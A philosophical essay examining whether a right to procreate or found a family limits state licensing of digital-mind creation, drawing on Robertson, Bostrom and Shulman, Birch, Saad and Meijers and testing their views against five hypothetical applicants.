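# Procreative Liberty and the Right to Found a Family as Limits on Licensing the Creation of Digital Minds

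## The licence, the objection and five test cases

A mind-creation licence is official permission that a person or organisation would need before creating a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests that matter morally. Some digital minds might be uploads, made by scanning a particular human brain and running the result on a computer. Others might be artificial systems with no human original. Because software is easy to copy, one digital mind could run as a great many separate copies, called instances. No country issues licences of this kind, although governments already exert some control over the release of powerful AI models for safety and security reasons. The proposal comes mainly from philosophers who think that companies, laboratories and private individuals may one day create minds quickly and cheaply, and who doubt that all of these creators would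 look after the minds they made.

Would-be creators could answer that the decision belongs to them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 recognises a right "to marry and to found a family", and liberal states do not normally require people to get permission before conceiving a child. If digital minds are persons, a state that licenses their creation decides in advance who may bring persons into existence, a power most people would refuse it in the human case.

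The dispute presupposes that digital minds can exist, and opinion on that is divided. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the probability that they will exist by 2100 at 65 per cent. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, maintains that AIs feel nothing and must remain that way, a position that fits a ban better than a licence. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, do not rule out artificial consciousness, but they argue that current neural networks are unlikely to have it and that, even if they did, it would be the wrong kind to ground personhood. If the sceptics are right about every machine ever built, there would be nothing to license, so the discussion below assumes, for the sake of argument, that they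 are wrong about some machines.

### Why some people want a licence

The main reason concerns the welfare of the minds themselves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of claims that they put forward tentatively, start from the motives of creators. Human children usually arrive among people disposed to love them. Profit-oriented firms and states may have no such disposition, and so, Bostrom and Shulman conclude, regulation must prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives. A life could fall short because the mind's keepers treated it badly, or because something in the mind's own constitution made it miserable however kindly they behaved. The rapid, cheap and potentially industrial character of AI reproduction makes the danger more pressing. (They also have reasons to do with voting and welfare payments for limiting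 mass copying.)

A designer who can choose a mind's motives can also choose how it will answer when asked whether it is glad to exist. The mind's consent, before or after its creation, is therefore weak evidence that its life is going well, and somebody else has to look at how the creator means to build and treat it. Bostrom and Shulman think that creators should aim for minds that would approve of their own creation, but should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

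The philosopher Bradford Saad makes a similar case in the newsletter essay *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*. Parents typically meet their obligations to their children without being forced to, and the law intervenes when they don't. Developers of digital minds have no biological drive to care for them and may not even recognise that they have made something that matters morally. Saad adds that digital minds will be cheap to copy but perhaps not to protect, so a state that promises them legal protection can keep the promise only up to some number of minds.

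Chomanski (2021), in *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, examined three arguments against creating potentially conscious AI and found that each, if applied consistently, would make human procreation morally problematic too. The argument from missing sympathy largely avoids this problem because it rests on a difference between ordinary parents and the likely makers of digital minds. For the same reason, it is much weaker against a maker who resembles a parent.

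It is also an argument for regulation in general, and a licence is only one way to regulate. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, proposes an actual licensing scheme. It would apply to companies that try to create artificial "sentience candidates", meaning systems that might, on credible evidence, be capable of feeling, and also to companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating one by accident. To get a licence a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, pay for the writing of one. Birch's suggestions for the code are these:

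- a rationale for the work, explaining how its benefits (replacing experiments on animals, for example) may balance the risks
- an evaluation of that rationale by a suitably independent panel
- immediate publication of any behaviour that scientists would regard as a marker of sentience in an animal
- openness about what work is going on, and how many sentience candidates it is producing and of what type

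The licence is modelled on the regulation of animal research. In the United Kingdom, nobody may lawfully experiment on sentient animals in complete secrecy. Researchers must explain and justify their work to panel members, who must keep what they learn confidential.

Birch concedes that the scheme's scope is a problem. If the regulator follows current theories of consciousness, the rule will cover some very simple systems and miss the large language models that started the public debate. If the rule includes those models, it will cover virtually the whole AI industry. Birch replies that a broad rule does less damage when its demands are moderate. For the same reason, Birch leans towards a licence over the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed global ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Birch considers a precaution disproportionate if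 a less harmful one would reduce the risk enough. Birch offers the licence as a proposal for citizens' assemblies to debate, and does not insist that it is the correct policy.

Another of Saad's essays, *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* (2026), presents a newer version of the licence as one option among several. A developer would need a licence before releasing any AI system whose features put the probability that it matters morally above a set threshold. Those features might include embodiment, continual learning and certain kinds of recurrent processing. The applicant might have to show that it had arranged some inexpensive protections, such as exit rights for the system, preservation of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and interviews about its welfare. Systems that passed higher thresholds would face heavier demands. The burden is partly intentional,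 since a company that finds the process tiresome may choose to build systems without the features that trigger it.

Birch's scheme requires a licence before anyone tries to create a sentience candidate. Saad's requires one before release. By then, training may already have produced the mind, and a creator who never released it might not need a licence. Strictly speaking, then, only Birch's scheme licenses the creation of minds. Both schemes are aimed mainly at companies, and it is unclear how either would treat a private person who wanted to make one mind and live with it.

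A licence that covered private people would need some standard for the mind itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a desire to leave their circumstances. It also suggests a possible ban on simulating a living person without that person's consent. An older proposal comes from Martine Rothblatt's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Rothblatt observes that nobody can consent to their own birth, and proposes that an ethics committee consent on behalf of a "mindclone", a digital copy of a person. On this view, parents implicitly give that consent for their biological children. The objector resents that a licence would move the decision from the parent to the committee.

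All of these differ from the licences that campaigners want for public safety. ControlAI, a campaign group, would require a licence to train any model using more than a set amount of computation, and applicants would have to present plans for limiting the model's risks, including procedures for shutting it down. A regulator could refuse that licence even if the model had no inner life, in which case the right to create persons would be irrelevant.

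### Prior restraint and the objection in steps

A licence is a prior restraint, a term from free speech law for a rule that forbids an act until an official permits it. An ordinary law leaves people free to act and penalises them afterwards for any harm. The alternatives listed in Saad's *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* include two that require no prior approval. A tax on systems with markers of moral status would make them more expensive but leave the decision with the developer. A liability regime would make developers pay after the fact for mistreating digital minds. A third essay by Saad, *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, favours a policy stricter than licensing. It would prevent anyone, however careful, from creating digital minds until certain conditions hold, such as reliable knowledge of what those minds' interests are.

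Supporters of a licence have to explain why punishing people afterwards would not be enough. One reason is that the harm may be hard to undo. Birch, following Metzinger, worries about a "suffering explosion" in which people create vast numbers of suffering minds, perhaps without realising it. He compares this with the spread of fast-growing chickens and intensive farming since the 1950s, which a government with foresight could have stopped far more easily than anyone can reverse it now. The harm may also be hard to detect because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, someone could create, imprison and mistreat a digital mind entirely inside a computer.

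That second reason also makes a licence harder to enforce, since anyone who can hide mistreatment can hide an unlicensed mind. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. An enforceable licence would therefore probably require inspection, and the objector can complain about both the licence and the inspection.

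The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) distinguishes a negative right to procreate, which is a right against coercive interference in decisions about procreation, from a positive right, which is an entitlement to assistance. Applied to digital minds, a negative right would bar the state from stopping a creator, while a positive right might oblige the state to supply the brain scanner or the computing time. The objection to a licence needs only the negative right, which makes the objection easier to defend but means that it does not cover a creator who cannot afford the hardware.

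Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. People have a right to create persons.
2. A mind-creation licence interferes with that right.
3. The interference is not justified.
4. Therefore the state may not require the licence.

These steps do not address how a mind is treated once it exists. Someone who accepts the argument can still want severe penalties for cruelty to digital minds and agree that their creators owe them support. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, held that procreators must make fair provision for their progeny. An objector may fully accept that duty while denying that officials should check in advance whether it will be met.

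Anyone who makes such a claim must answer four questions, and the claim fails if it fails on any one of them. The first is whether the right covers the act. A right to have children plainly protects conception, but whether it protects starting a program on a server depends on what the right is for. The second is who holds the right. The phrase "people have a right" leaves this unclear, and a company or a digital mind might want to make the claim as well as a human being. The third is whether there is interference. A form that officials approve within an hour for every applicant burdens a creator far less than a panel that may deliberate for a year and then refuse. The fourth is whether the interference is justified. Few people think that procreative rights are absolute, so the answer usually depends on proportionality, the test of whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim without burdening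 the right too heavily. The welfare case belongs under this fourth question, and it has unusual weight because the licence would exist to protect the same being that the claimant asserts a right to create.

### Five applicants

The answers will differ between applicants. In each case below, suppose that the new mind would have moral status and that the law requires a licence to create it.

A woman wants to run an upload of herself while she goes on living as before. The upload would wake with her memories and then lead its own life. She agrees to the scan, so a rule against simulating living people without their consent would not stop her. But she is not planning to raise anybody, since the upload would begin as an adult, and it is hard to say whether she would be having a child, acquiring a twin or extending her own life. A right to found a family fits some of these descriptions better than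 others.

A couple want to raise a digital child blended from scans of both their brains. This is the closest of the five cases to ordinary parenthood, because both partners contribute something of themselves and expect to spend years caring for the child. The worry about missing parental sympathy is therefore weakest here. The worry about the mind's constitution remains, because a blend of two brains might go wrong in ways that affection could not repair. If the objection fails for this couple, it is hard to see which applicant it would help.

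A researcher wants to build a mind to study consciousness. The researcher does not want a child and may need to confine the mind, observe it constantly or switch it off. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) raises the question of whether destroying an AI system that matters morally would be comparable to killing an animal, and raises similar doubts about confinement and surveillance. Birch's review panels seem well suited to this applicant, who may have a stronger claim to scientific freedom than to procreative liberty.

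A company wants to run a million instances of a digital mind for its customers. Bostrom and Shulman, Birch, and Saad all seem to have this kind of applicant most in mind. The company wants the minds for the work they do, and any flaw in their constitution would be repeated a million times. Saad rejects the idea that developers are entitled to create beings that matter morally and then use them as mere tools without considering their interests. The company might reply that its shareholders and staff are human beings with rights of their own, but it would still have to show that they exercise their right to have children through the company.

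In the final case, a digital person wants to copy itself a thousand times. It can appeal to Bostrom and Shulman's principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on, and argue that if humans may reproduce without asking, so may it. Bostrom and Shulman answer that equal status does not require identical rules, and that the ease of copying may call for different rules on reproduction. They describe how, if there were market demand for compliance, an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to the arrangement. The copier's sympathy for its copies, which might exceed any parent's, does not remove this danger.

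## Robertson's theory of procreative liberty

John Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas whose *Children of Choice* appeared in 1994, gave the best-known defence of the right to create persons. He wrote about what people may do in fertility clinics and, later, about how far they may go in selecting, altering or cloning their children. Fox, in *Privatizing Procreative Liberty in the Shadow of Eugenics*, describes the theory as adding a freedom to reproduce without sex to the more familiar freedom to have sex without reproducing.

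### Why the burden falls on the state

Robertson defines procreative liberty as the freedom to have children or to avoid having them. *Pushing the boundaries* (O'Donovan 2018), an article on womb transplants, quotes the central passages of his book. Robertson starts from the claim that reproduction is central to a person's identity, dignity and sense of meaning. He argues that someone who has to bear an unwanted child, or who cannot have a wanted one, loses control over something that will shape the rest of their life. He thinks this should persuade both people who care most about individual autonomy and people who see marriage mainly as a setting for raising children. He infers from the importance of the choice that people have a moral right to make it, which holds unless there is a very good reason to limit it.

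Robertson holds that people who want to limit a reproductive choice must show that it threatens "substantial harm to the tangible interests of others". Moral disapproval is not enough. In *Procreative Liberty in the Era of Genomics* (2003), he adds that the right is more than a permission, because it places other people and the state under a duty not to interfere. But the right is only presumptive. In *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom* (2008), he explains that a law can infringe procreative liberty without violating it if the opposing interests are weighty enough.

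Licensing schemes, Birch's included, normally require the applicant to justify going ahead, whereas Robertson would require the regulator to justify stopping the applicant. The difference may be small when the facts are clear, but it decides the case when they are not, and nobody has a reliable way of telling whether a computer program suffers. A regulator who could not tell how a digital mind would fare would therefore have to refuse the licence under the usual rule and grant it under Robertson's.

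Robertson would accept that consequence for fertility treatment. In *Procreative Liberty and Harm to Offspring in Assisted Reproduction* (2004), he denies that a state may regulate on "speculative grounds" that would not justify restricting intercourse. But his presumption is easier to defend for fertility treatment than for digital minds, because people know from long experience roughly how human children fare, and nobody has comparable experience of digital minds.

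Feminist critics such as Dorothy Roberts object that the theory neglects social inequality. Robertson replied to Roberts in *Reproduction and Rights* (1995). Other philosophers doubt that procreation deserves special protection at all.

### From intercourse to donors and surrogates

Robertson infers a constitutional right from United States court decisions on sterilisation, contraception and abortion, so he needs a further argument to extend it to assisted reproduction. In *Reproductive Rights and Reproductive Technology in 2030* (Robertson, 2011), he argues that infertile people, like fertile people, want to have heirs, nurture children and enjoy their company. If those interests are the reason for protecting conception through intercourse, they are equally a reason for protecting conception in a laboratory.

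Robertson's earlier article *Procreative Liberty and the State's Burden of Proof in Regulating Noncoital Reproduction* (1988) makes the point with an analogy. If printing books in braille required chemical processes that endangered people or the environment, a state might have reasons for regulating braille that it does not have for regulating other books. But Robertson thinks the regulation should still have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test United States courts apply, because blind people have as much interest in reading as anyone else.

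Robertson applies the same reasoning to donors and surrogates. Some people cannot have a child without another person's egg, sperm or womb, and a ban on getting that help, or on paying for it, would stop them from reproducing. The 2011 article follows an imaginary married couple, Larry and David. Larry's sister donates the eggs, David provides the sperm, and a nurse carries the pregnancy for $75,000. Only David has a direct genetic tie to the child, but Robertson thinks that Larry's interest in rearing a spouse's child deserves the same treatment.

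Robertson does not think couples who need an egg, sperm and a surrogate all at once are exercising procreative liberty. They contribute "neither genes nor gestation", so in his view they are arranging a conception and pregnancy in order to adopt the child. His view of pregnancy without a genetic tie changed over the years. In 2003 he held that a woman who carries an embryo made from other people's eggs and sperm is not, strictly speaking, reproducing. In 2008 he left open whether such a pregnancy was enough, and his 2011 wording implies that it is. All of these versions require more than the wish to raise a child.

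### A child who would not otherwise exist

Opponents of assisted reproduction often appeal to the welfare of the child. By 2004 several studies had suggested a link between in vitro fertilisation and both low birth weight and major malformations, and some clinics worried about treating people who might be poor parents. Robertson answers that a technique does not harm a child who could not have existed without it. He allows only one exception, a life so bad that it would be better not to live it. He has in mind a child for whom every moment is excruciating, and he thinks there would then be a duty to end the child's life.

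This answer relies on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose, to adapt one of his examples, that a woman knows any child she conceives in June will have a withered arm, and a child conceived in July will not. She doesn't want to wait, so she conceives in June and has a daughter, Anna, who has a withered arm and is glad to be alive. Waiting would not have given Anna two healthy arms, because a different egg and sperm would have met in July and produced a different child. Since Anna's only alternative was never to exist, her mother's choice has not made her worse off, and it need not have made anyone else worse off either. Yet most people think the woman should have waited. The problem is to explain what was wrong with her choice if it harmed no one.

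Robertson accepts that heavy drinking during pregnancy harms the child, because the same child would have existed without it, and in better health. His argument covers only choices on which the child's existence depends.

Parfit's own response doesn't require a victim. If the same number of people will live whichever choice someone makes, Parfit suggests, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. The philosopher Dan Brock uses this principle to argue that parents who could screen for serious genetic disease do wrong if they don't. The principle explains why Anna's mother should have waited, since she would have had one child either way. But it doesn't apply to an infertile couple whose only possible child faces some risk, because their alternative is to have no child. Robertson also suspects that once Brock allows for parents with good reasons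 of their own, the principle may excuse anyone who would have a child only on their own terms.

Other writers still ask whether a birth wrongs the child, but they use a different standard. Bonnie Steinbock and Ron McClamrock think that a birth can wrong a child who will not have a minimally decent life, even if that life is better than nothing. Carl Coleman, a legal scholar, objects to "gratuitous suffering", meaning suffering that patients could have avoided by pursuing their goals as parents in some other way. Robertson replies to the first proposal that, on some readings, very few lives would fall short of the standard. That may well be true of human births, but it doesn't help with artificial minds, because their makers could create as many lives below the standard as they liked.

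Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, rejects the comparison with non-existence. In her view, pain and disability are harms even to someone whose life is worth having overall. It can be right to injure someone without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks a person's arm pulling them from a wreck. It is much harder to justify injuring someone only to benefit them, and parents expose every child to serious harms without the child's consent. This reply explains what Anna might complain of, but it also makes all procreation morally doubtful, including unassisted procreation, which is not licensed.

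Robertson came to accept that a person may have no right to do something even though it harms no child. The 2004 article imagines a man who conceals his HIV infection and donates sperm, which leads to the birth of several infected children. Had he been honest, those children would not exist, so on Robertson's view he has not harmed them, though he has wronged the recipients by deceiving them. Robertson argues that even without the deception, the man may have had no right to donate. He does not intend to rear the children, so he is not pursuing the goods that make procreation worth protecting, and the state needs a much weaker reason to stop him.

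### Which projects count as reproduction

That argument makes the definition of procreation decide much of what the harm test was supposed to decide. Robertson's definition falls between two other views, which are described in *Custom-made Kids Likely in the Future, Robertson Predicts*, the University of Virginia School of Law's report of a talk he gave there. "Strict traditionalists" regard children as gifts and think that technology devalues them. Libertarians think that people may choose whatever genes they want for their children. Robertson calls his own position "modern traditionalism". It allows new techniques when they serve the old purpose of having healthy offspring, but it does not protect everything that someone might want to do with an embryo. He told the audience that using a celebrity's genes to make a child might not count as reproduction at all.

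He also asks whether people would have a child without the technique. If a couple would have a child only if they could screen embryos for a disease, a ban on screening stops them from reproducing. If they would have a child anyway, the ban frustrates a preference that his theory does not protect. The test has the odd result that a couple who would accept any child have a weaker claim to screening than a couple who would rather have no child than an unscreened one.

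Robertson tied the right more closely to rearing over time. In 2003 he wrote that people need not always intend to rear the child. A year later he suggested that people who procreate with no plan for the child's upbringing may not be exercising the right, because they are not seeking the usual goals of passing on genes and rearing and enjoying the company of offspring.

Cloning tests the definition because it copies nearly all of one person's genes into a new person. In *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases be Prohibited*, Robertson (2000) distinguishes a couple who have no other way to have a healthy, biologically related child from a fertile couple who would simply prefer a clone. He finds the first couple's claim plausible, but says it must be weighed against the dangers. By 2008 he held that cloning by fertile people falls outside any coherent idea of reproductive autonomy.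 In 2011 he softened this to "less protection", under which the state would need only a rational basis for a ban, the most lenient test that United States courts apply. His reason is that fertile people can have genetically related children by safer means.

Robertson also considers parents who want to make a child less capable than it would otherwise be. He calls this the "Bladerunner Problem", after the film about manufactured servants with artificially short lives. The parents might say that they would not have had the child otherwise, and by the non-identity argument they would then not have harmed it. Robertson again questions whether they are reproducing in the sense that matters, and he expects very few genuine cases. The limit in *Children of Choice* is that people must aim to produce "healthy, normal children for rearing". Hurley (2014), in a hostile review of the book, calls this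 arbitrary, since Robertson has no account of human nature that could define "healthy" and "normal". The complaint has more force for digital minds, because the first of a kind can't be compared with others like it, as a doctor can compare a baby with other babies.

### The theory applied to the five applicants

Taken literally, the requirement of genes or gestation excludes all five applicants, because a brain scan does not pass on DNA and nobody is pregnant. The theory can cover them only if copying the structure of a brain is a fair counterpart to passing on genes. An applicant might defend this comparison the way Robertson defends in vitro fertilisation, by arguing that the new method serves the same interests. Suppose for now that the comparison is legitimate.

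The couple who want to raise a blended digital child then have a good claim, since both contribute to its make-up and both intend to rear it. But for Robertson it would also matter whether they could have a child another way. If they can, they resemble the fertile couple who would prefer a clone, and the state could fairly easily justify stopping them. If they can't, their need is much stronger, although the scan would still not give them the genetic tie he thought so important.

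The woman who wants to run an upload of herself is closer to someone who clones herself for no medical reason. She copies one whole person and has nobody to rear. She has no claim under Robertson's 2008 wording and only a weak one under his 2011 wording.

The digital person has a stronger claim than she does, at least to a single copy. It has no eggs or sperm, so copying may be its only way to reproduce, and Robertson's case for cloning was strongest for someone with no other way. (Whether a digital person can hold the right at all is a separate question.) A thousand copies are harder to defend. Like the upload, they would need no rearing, and in 2008 Robertson left open whether reproductive freedom extends even to having twins through in vitro fertilisation when other people bear much of the cost.

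Making many copies can also cause a kind of harm to which the non-identity argument does not apply. The 2004 article credits Melinda Roberts and Philip Peters with the point that, if clones from one source make each other's lives worse, making fewer would have left those few better off. If the thousand copies must share a fixed amount of computing time, for example, and their original had stopped at ten, each of those ten could have had a hundred times as much. Those ten would have existed either way, so the other 990 leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

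The researcher falls outside the theory because Robertson does not treat research on embryos as reproduction, and building a mind to study it is even less like reproduction. The company also falls outside the theory. Robertson says that people who obtain someone else's DNA to make a clone are not themselves reproducing, and a firm that runs a million minds for its customers has no parental project of its own.

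Even the couple could expect some regulation. In the 2011 article Robertson looks favourably on laws under which a court or state agency reviews a surrogacy contract in advance, to make sure that the surrogate understands the risks and has chosen freely, so he does not think prior official review is wrong in itself. He would also accept a cap on the number of embryos a clinic transfers at one time, because patients can freeze the rest for later, but not a cap that made it harder to have a child at all. A limit on how many instances may run at once, with the others stored as files, looks like the digital counterpart of the first cap. Where a technique imposes unusually high costs on others, Robertson suggests, as an alternative to a ban, restricting it to people who commit to rearing the child and can cover those costs. A mind-creation licence with conditions like these might survive his objections,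 but one that a panel could refuse because it found the project distasteful would not.

### When the creator sets the capacity to suffer

Robertson's harm test is easier to accept for human reproduction because parents have little control over how much their child can suffer. The maker of a digital mind might have a great deal of control. Suppose a company could build either of two minds for the same job. One would feel mild discomfort when it made a mistake. The other would spend an hour of each day in agony, but would have enough satisfaction in the remaining hours for its life to be worth living. The company chooses the second because it works more carefully. If the two designs are different minds, the second is not harmed by being created under Robertson's test, since the company could not have created that same mind without the agony. A regulator who had to prove harm to the mind could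 therefore refuse a licence only if the mind's life would be worse than never existing.

If the pain is a setting that the company could have turned down without changing which mind it was making, the case resembles drinking during pregnancy, and the company has harmed the mind. Whether it has done so therefore depends on whether the setting is part of the mind's identity, a question with no agreed answer. A company that wanted to avoid blame would have a motive to build the pain into the design, so that removing it would produce a different mind. This would be harder with an upload, which arguably remains the same mind when someone adjusts its sensitivity to pain.

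A designer could also manipulate the exception for unbearable lives. Robertson says that cloned children, once born, have an interest in living when seen from their own perspective. A designer could give a wretched mind a strong desire to go on living, but that desire would prove as little as the designed consent that Bostrom and Shulman distrust. Where the exception does apply, it creates a duty to end the life, but by then the suffering that a licence was meant to prevent has already begun.

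Robertson could still deny that the right protects the company, because the company is not reproducing. The state would then need only a modest reason to stop it, and the daily hour of agony would surely be enough. But he could not give this answer about people who really are acting as parents. Suppose the couple make their digital child unusually sensitive to pain because they believe that suffering deepens character, and they fully intend to love and raise the child. Robertson might call this diminishment and doubt that it is part of reproduction. Yet he also rejects the philosopher David Archard's view that the right does not cover people who have a child who has no decent chance of a happy life. Robertson thinks it covers them as long as they are willing to nurture and rear the child.

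Parfit's principle condemns the couple's choice because they could have had one child who suffered less. So does a standard like Steinbock and McClamrock's, if the pain is bad enough. A defender of Robertson who wanted to protect digital minds could adopt either of them and keep the rest of the theory, including the burden of proof. The regulator would then have to show that the mind would probably fall below the chosen standard, rather than that it would be better off never existing.

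## Which interests a right to procreate protects

Treating a brain scan as a counterpart to DNA helps the five applicants only if passing on genes is a part of reproduction worth protecting, and many philosophers doubt that it is. People who have a child in the usual way use their own bodies, pass on their genes, go through a pregnancy or share in a partner's, raise the child, and often carry out one of the main plans of their lives. Any of these might justify a right to procreate. It rarely matters which one does, because they usually occur together, but someone who wants to run a mind on a server will do only some of them.

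### The body and pregnancy

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer quoted by Dillard (2010) in *Future Children as Property*, thinks that each person alone must decide whether their body will be the source of another life. This explains why forced sterilisation and forced abortion are wrong. But Meijers (2020), in *The Value in Procreation*, points out that it shows only that the state may not enforce a limit by those means, not that people have a right to exceed the limit. Conly (2016), in *One child*, compares exceeding the limit to repeatedly trespassing across a distant corner of someone's field. The owner may not shoot the trespasser, even if nothing else would stop them, but the trespasser still has no right to be there. Conly proposes taxes and fines for people who have more than one child, since these don't interfere with their bodies.

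Refusing to license a digital mind also does not interfere with anyone's body. The woman and the couple have their brains scanned, and a ban on scanning might interfere with their control of their bodies, but the licence is for running the result. Earl (2021), in *Against Procreative Moral Rights*, denies that an embryo in a laboratory is part of the body of the woman who supplied the egg, because it has its own genetic code and has always been outside her. The point about genetic code is weaker for an upload, which shares its original's structure, but an upload has also always been outside its original's body.

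An interest in pregnancy supports the applicants even less, because none of the five cases involves a pregnancy. Anca Gheaus, a philosopher of the family, argues that carrying a baby gives a woman a claim to raise that baby. Meijers replies that this doesn't show why becoming pregnant is valuable in the first place. Other philosophers value the experience of pregnancy for its own sake, and Earl is willing to assume a right to it.

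### Genes and their digital substitutes

David Heyd, whom Meijers discusses, describes having children as a kind of self-expansion. He concedes that living on through a child is an illusory consolation, but says people can't aim for any better kind of immortality. Quigley (2010), in *A Right to Reproduce?*, imagines a man who says that passing on his genes gives him his identity, dignity and meaning in life. Even if he is sincere, hardly anyone would agree that he may distribute his sperm without restriction.

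Meijers's counterexample is Rousseau, who had five children with his partner and abandoned them all as foundlings. It is hard to see how the couple extended themselves into the future in any important sense, and adoptive parents seem to do so better without a genetic tie. Meijers concludes that the value of self-extension comes either from projects that outlast one's life or from being a parent. He admits that he still has the intuition that there is something valuable about having biological offspring, but he finds little argument for it.

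Whether a scan can substitute for genes depends on why people want to pass on their genes. Meijers counts it as self-extension when other people take on one's features, which may be values and plans as well as genes. By that measure, an upload extends a person more than any child does, because it starts with all of that person's beliefs, while a child inherits half of a parent's genes and may reject everything the parent believes.

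But liberals limit how far parents may extend themselves in this way. In Meijers's example, a mother who once dreamed of becoming a pharmacist may not force her daughter into pharmacy. The mother can have the wish and still leave her daughter free. Someone who makes an upload can't hold back like that, because the upload starts out with its original's ambitions. (It may not mind, since it will remember forming them.)

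Other people want a place in a family line. Robeyns (2021), in *Is Procreation Special?*, describes each person without children as the last node in a long genealogy, which a child extends. A child blended from two scans could come after both its parents in that line. An upload, if it has a place there at all, belongs beside its original, as another child of the same mother and father. A blended child is therefore a better substitute for someone who wants a descendant, while an upload better suits someone who wants to continue. But if the blend includes the couple's opinions and memories, the child, like an upload, would be a continuation of them rather than a descendant. A blend limited to something like temperament would be closer to what parents pass on through their genes.

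### Rearing a child

The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock rejects any right to pass on genes without an intention to rear. As Quigley explains, Steinbock sees the right to reproduce as a right to have one's own children to raise. Meijers gives the fullest argument for a right of this kind, starting from the difficulty that a liberal state is not supposed to favour one idea of the good life over another and doesn't owe people whatever their own idea requires. For example, someone whose plans all depend on owning a Ferrari has no right to one.

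Meijers argues that parenthood differs from the Ferrari because it gives people things that matter on almost any view of a good life, such as love, trust and meaningful activity. He compares it to a job. For someone with poor prospects at work, raising a child may be the only creative work available. This supports a right to be a parent, but not yet a right to procreate. To connect the two, he notes that would-be parents need a child to raise, that the state should not take babies from the women who bore them, and that adoption is often expensive and hard to arrange. He concludes that people have a weighty interest in procreating when it is necessary for becoming a parent.

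Meijers's theory suits digital creators better than Robertson's in one way, because it requires neither a genetic link nor gestation. He defines a procreator as anyone whose desire to create a new life leads to the act that creates it. But somebody suitable must intend to rear the child, and Meijers says his arguments do not support a right to procreate out of curiosity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Hannan and Leland, who question whether the value of a relationship can justify creating someone with a child's special vulnerability to its parents. A doctor's wish for patients would not justify making people ill. Meijers answers the related charge that parents use their children as means. He says that nobody can treat a child as an end before it exists, so what matters is how the parents treat it afterwards. This doesn't fully answer the objection about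 vulnerability. Human parents can add that everyone has to begin as a child, so they could not have created the same person without the helplessness.

The couple who want a blended digital child might not have that excuse. If they could create a capable adult but chose an infant, they would be making someone helpless partly to enjoy caring for that person. They could reasonably reply that growing up is good for a person, and that an adult with an invented past would have missed something. But neither reply would justify creating a child that never grows up, which some parents might like even better.

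The interest in rearing largely disappears if the new mind needs no childhood. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whose account Meijers builds on, think that no other relationship can replace the one between parent and child. The child has not chosen it, the parent makes decisions for the child's own good and inevitably shapes its values, and the child's love is spontaneous and unconditional. An upload has not chosen to exist either, but the woman who made it should not overrule its decisions, and its values are already formed. It might need money, legal papers and someone to explain what has happened, and she may well owe it these things, but providing them would be more like helping a relative who has just arrived from abroad than bringing up a child.

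Quigley accepts that rearing is the most promising basis for the right and still rejects it. One of her reasons is that the strength of the interest varies between people and over time. If Y doesn't want children now but will in five years, it seems absurd to say that Y has no right until then. (Quigley also complains that tests of parental ability fall only on people who need fertility treatment, but that is a reason to object to the tests rather than to doubt the interest.)

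Robeyns's theory offers a reply to Quigley's problem. She treats procreative parenting as a capability, meaning a real opportunity to do or be something that people have reason to value. Someone who never wants children can still value having had the choice. The reply seems right, since a contented single person still has the right to marry. *The Right to Reproduce*, a chapter on feminist bioethics, avoids the problem by basing the right on the need to protect marginalised groups from pressure not to have children.

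Quigley instead proposes a right to equal concern and respect when a society decides who gets help to reproduce. If that right extended to creating digital minds, an applicant could demand fair criteria but not a licence.

### The project of a lifetime

Fox's book *Birth Rights and Wrongs* makes a claim similar to Robertson's about identity and meaning. According to West's *Intentional Procreation* (2021), Fox argues that reproductive intentions are central to people's most deeply held plans, so courts should compensate patients when a clinic negligently destroys their eggs or mislabels sperm. West replies that many people have children without intending to, some of them under coercion, and that Fox should have asked how these intentions came to seem so precious. Even if Fox is right, the argument supports a claim against careless professionals, which is compatible with a licensing requirement.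 Similarly, a builder who wrecks a house owes its owner compensation even though the council could have refused permission to build it.

Earl's objection is more general. A state that limits tourism to Machu Picchu to protect the ruins does not wrong people who have dreamed all their lives of seeing them, and Earl asks what makes procreation different.

How much a project matters to someone doesn't settle whether the state may require a licence for it. Founding a company can matter as much as having a child, yet the state doesn't wrong a bank's founder merely by requiring a licence. A novelist needs no licence because freedom of expression protects her, and it protects people who write only for money just as fully as people who care about writing above all else. Nor does a project's importance give anyone a right to create a person as part of it. If a novelist could finish a book only by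 creating a conscious character to talk to, she would have a strong motive to create one, but it is hard to see how she would have a right to.

Robeyns tries to explain why children are different. She imagines two neighbours, Pearl, who has two children, and Ann, who has none. Ann thinks this entitles her to use as much of the planet's resources as Pearl's family does, perhaps by heating a swimming pool. Robeyns disagrees, because people can express themselves artistically in many ways and can give up the most damaging ones, but the only way to have the experience of raising a child is to have a child. This may well answer Earl's question about Machu Picchu. But on this account the relationship with the child is what can't be replaced, so the answer doesn't help an applicant who doesn't intend to raise anyone.

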